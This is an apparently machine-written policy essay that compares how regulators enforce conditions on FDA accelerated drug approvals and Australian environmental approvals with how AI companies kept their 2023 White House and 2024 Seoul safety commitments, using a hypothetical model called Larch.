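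Keeping the condition does not always settle the original question either. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to full approval. The confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer in only 34 of them. Other trials showed slower disease or better quality of life, which can matter a great deal to patients. Still, the researchers rated the benefit as low in 23 of the 98 trials they could score. Larch's developer could similarly deliver a promised study of misuse on time that is too weak to show whether the safeguards work.

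### Conditions due before approval and after it

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, after the dispute over aducanumab. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, set enrolment targets and milestones, and withdraw approvals through a faster procedure. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

Before the reform, companies often waited until after approval to start confirmatory trials. The FDA required 50 confirmatory trials for new drugs that received accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018, and only 20 were running at the time of approval, according to *Feasibility of Using Real-world Data to Emulate Postapproval Confirmatory Clinical Trials*.

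In draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA wrote that it generally intends to use its new power to withhold approval until the trial is under way. It counts a trial as under way if the completion date is consistent with diligent work, the company's progress gives enough assurance that it will finish on time, and patients have begun to enrol. If a trial starts with a small study of doses, enrolment in that part does not count. A law that required Larch's identity checks to be "under way" before release would need similar detail, or the developer could comply by signing a contract with a supplier.

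The guidance allows exceptions, such as for some very rare diseases or for trials that depend on an outbreak that has not happened yet. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

Timing affects the quality of the evidence as well as the company's motivation. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so the FDA may require a company to finish enrolling participants before approval. Some AI tests have the same problem. For example, comparing novice attackers with and without Larch is harder once anyone can use it.

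Three sets of figures compare cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were under way at approval with those whose trials were not. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues measured the time to full approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) measured how long drugs had been on the market for a particular use before losing approval for it. The third set is the FDA's, reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

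| Time from accelerated approval to: | Trial under way at approval | Trial not under way |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval, 102 uses (median) | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Full approval or withdrawal, 132 uses (median) | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Withdrawal, 31 uses (median) | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |
| Full approval, FDA's own data (average) | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |

The gap is large and consistent, but much of it could come from starting trials earlier. Suppose a trial takes five years whenever it starts. If the company begins it two years before approval, patients wait three years after approval for the answer. If the company begins it a year after approval, they wait six. Patients benefit from the earlier answer either way, but the figures do not prove that companies work harder at a condition when part of it is due before approval.

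Companies may also start trials early when they have a promising drug. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that trials showing a high clinical benefit led to full approval in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. They excluded 34 uses still awaiting an outcome, which probably include some of the slowest trials. In the study of withdrawals, drugs with an early trial at first seemed less likely to lose their approval, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many factors.

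Nearly all these approvals came before the 2022 law, so the comparisons cannot show the law's effect. More recent figures are hard to interpret. According to *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, the average time to full approval fell from 57 months in 1992–2014 to 38 months in 2015–2025. The later figure is probably too low, because a drug approved in 2022 that needs six years to confirm its benefit is not yet in the average. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the reform has been well received, based partly on interviews with 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations. A good reception is weaker evidence that the reform works than a change in completion rates would be.

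The drug record supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a regulator can ensure a company begins a task, by withholding approval until it does, but has much less control over when the company finishes. Companies missed about half of the deadlines that fell after approval.

### Who checks environmental conditions in Australia

FDA officials know which trials they are waiting for, whereas environmental regulators have attached thousands of conditions to projects and then often failed to check whether they were met. Tinker and colleagues measured how many proposed mitigations English authorities made binding, and Australian auditors have examined what a government did once mitigations were binding.

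Under Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999, a company needs the environment minister's approval for a project that may significantly harm a nationally protected species or place. By September 2013 the government had approved 635 such projects, with about 8,000 conditions. The department had around 24 people to monitor those conditions, or about 330 conditions per person.

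In *Managing Compliance with Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 Conditions* (2014), the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits the federal government, examined the department's records on 64 of the projects. For 44 of them (69%), the department had kept only limited evidence of active monitoring between July 2010 and December 2013. Even a call to ask whether work had started would have counted as monitoring. Some staff may have made calls without recording them, but the department could not then use what they had learned.

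Companies had failed to submit 22 management plans and 18 compliance reports on time, and many were more than 18 months late. The department did not know that eight of the plans were overdue. The auditors found 151 breaches in total, and for 88 of them they found no evidence that monitoring staff had told the investigators or recorded the breach centrally. A count based on the department's central records would therefore have missed more than half of the breaches.

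Most of the unreported breaches were technical, such as submitting a plan late. Lateness can still matter, because a plan to protect a rare bird is of little use once the company has cleared the trees. About a third of the approvals did not require companies to report their own breaches, and some conditions were too vague to enforce.

By 2017 the department had fully carried out three of the auditors' five recommendations and partly carried out the other two. ANAO judged that the department was better able to tell whether companies were complying. The department was still slow to make broader improvements.

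The next audit, in 2020, examined conditions that companies had to meet before starting work. These conditions resemble the trial that the FDA wants under way before approval, but they were much weaker in practice. ANAO found that when a company announced it was starting, the department had no procedure for checking that the company had met them. The department's records of which projects had started were also unreliable. It had received reports on work already begun on 55 projects that it had not recorded as started.

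The difference is whether the regulator has to act before the company can proceed. A drug company cannot sell its drug until the FDA approves it, but the Australian projects already had the minister's approval, so work could start if officials did nothing. A licence that required Larch's identity checks to be running "before release" would have the same weakness if the developer could launch the model just by notifying the regulator.

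The 2020 audit also found that 79% of the approvals it examined had conditions that contained errors or departed from the department's own guidance. One case shows how a concession can weaken later conditions. A company in Queensland offered to protect land elsewhere to make up for harm to koalas. The department considered the offer inadequate but accepted it in 2015, after long negotiations. The company argued that, to be consistent, the department should accept a similar offer for a second project, and the department accepted a modified version in 2018. Officials drafted a letter telling the company to follow the policy in future, but never sent it. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have many more chances to cite an earlier exception.

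More recent checks have focused on these promises to protect land elsewhere. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, by April 2024 the department had found breaches in 13 of the first 104 approvals it reviewed and had issued six infringement notices to five companies. That is much better than the 2014 audit might have suggested, but these were desk reviews of documents, which may not show whether koalas can live on the land.

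### What companies did with their 2023 promises to the White House

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers voluntary ones. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights.

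Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents for answers. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The evidence ends in December 2024, several generations of models ago, so the scores are a poor guide to how the same companies behave today.

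The scores also depend on judgement, because many of the promises were vague. Two researchers scored every answer separately and initially agreed on 363 of 480. A promise to "empower" safety teams was especially hard to interpret.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

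The study measures what companies disclosed, so it cannot establish which of them had the safeguards. If Larch's developer encrypted the weights, limited access to six employees and published nothing about these measures, it would score zero. A competitor that described its access controls on its website but let contractors bypass them would score a point. Disclosure is still worth measuring, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise without evidence. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could publish nothing and still have kept the other seven.

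High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them got full marks. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if another of their actions undermined it.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, or that they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. This fits the pattern in pollution planning, where firms adopted the measures that also suited them. But the study cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise.

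### Frameworks promised in Seoul

The promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework was easier to check, because it called for a specific document by a deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. By METR's count in December 2025, ten months after the original deadline, eight of the twenty current signatories had still not published a framework.

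The eight companies that failed to publish a framework might still have restricted their models carefully, but outsiders would have no standard to judge them by. The number of published frameworks also does not show whether the other twelve, which kept their promise to write down their safeguards, actually used them.

The most important promise made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model without sufficient mitigation, is almost impossible to check from outside. If a company releases a model, the public cannot tell whether the company judged the risk carefully, judged it badly, or ignored its own staff.

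Reports on individual models provide better evidence, but they often come out too late for outsiders to challenge a release. OpenAI, for example, published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, which was soon enough to inform customers but too late for outsiders to object beforehand.

Publishing a detailed report can also expose a company to criticism that a more secretive competitor avoids. The case against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex relied heavily on the company's own admission that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had left that out, its safeguards would have been no better, but its critics would have had less evidence. A count of alleged breaches may therefore make a candid developer look worse than a careless one that publishes little.

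### How far these records apply to AI

Researchers could count late drug trials because the FDA publishes each requirement with its original due date and current status. The Australian auditors could search a government department's files. No comparable public register lists the conditions that AI developers have accepted, and most evidence of a breach is in the developers' own logs. If Larch's staff stopped reviewing alerts in March, customers probably wouldn't notice. An outside assessor could find out, but at present usually needs the developer's permission to see the logs.

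AI models are also replaced much sooner than drugs. A drug remains the same substance throughout a three-year confirmatory trial. If Larch's developer promised a three-year study of misuse, most customers would have stopped using the model by the time the results came out, and its successors might have quite different safeguards. Conditions due after release are therefore even less useful for AI than for drugs, unless they produce results within weeks or apply to later models as well.

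Frequent releases could help a regulator that had the power to withhold permission. A drug company with an overdue trial may not need another approval for years, whereas an AI developer will probably want to release something within months. A regulator could refuse to consider the next model until the developer had met the conditions on Larch. No American regulator has that power over frontier models today.

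Finally, most of the AI record concerns promises that no law enforced. California's SB 53 and the European Commission's power to fine developers took effect only this year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Neither the drug deadlines nor the White House scores show how developers will behave under these laws. Drug companies were late even though they risked losing an approval, a risk developers don't face under SB 53 because it grants no approvals. But the 2023 promises carried no penalty, so even a small fine might improve on that record.

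The public should know early in the new year which of the six companies in the White House accord hired outside auditors by the 31 December deadline, because that question has a yes-or-no answer. It will take much longer to learn what the auditors found and whether the companies acted on it.
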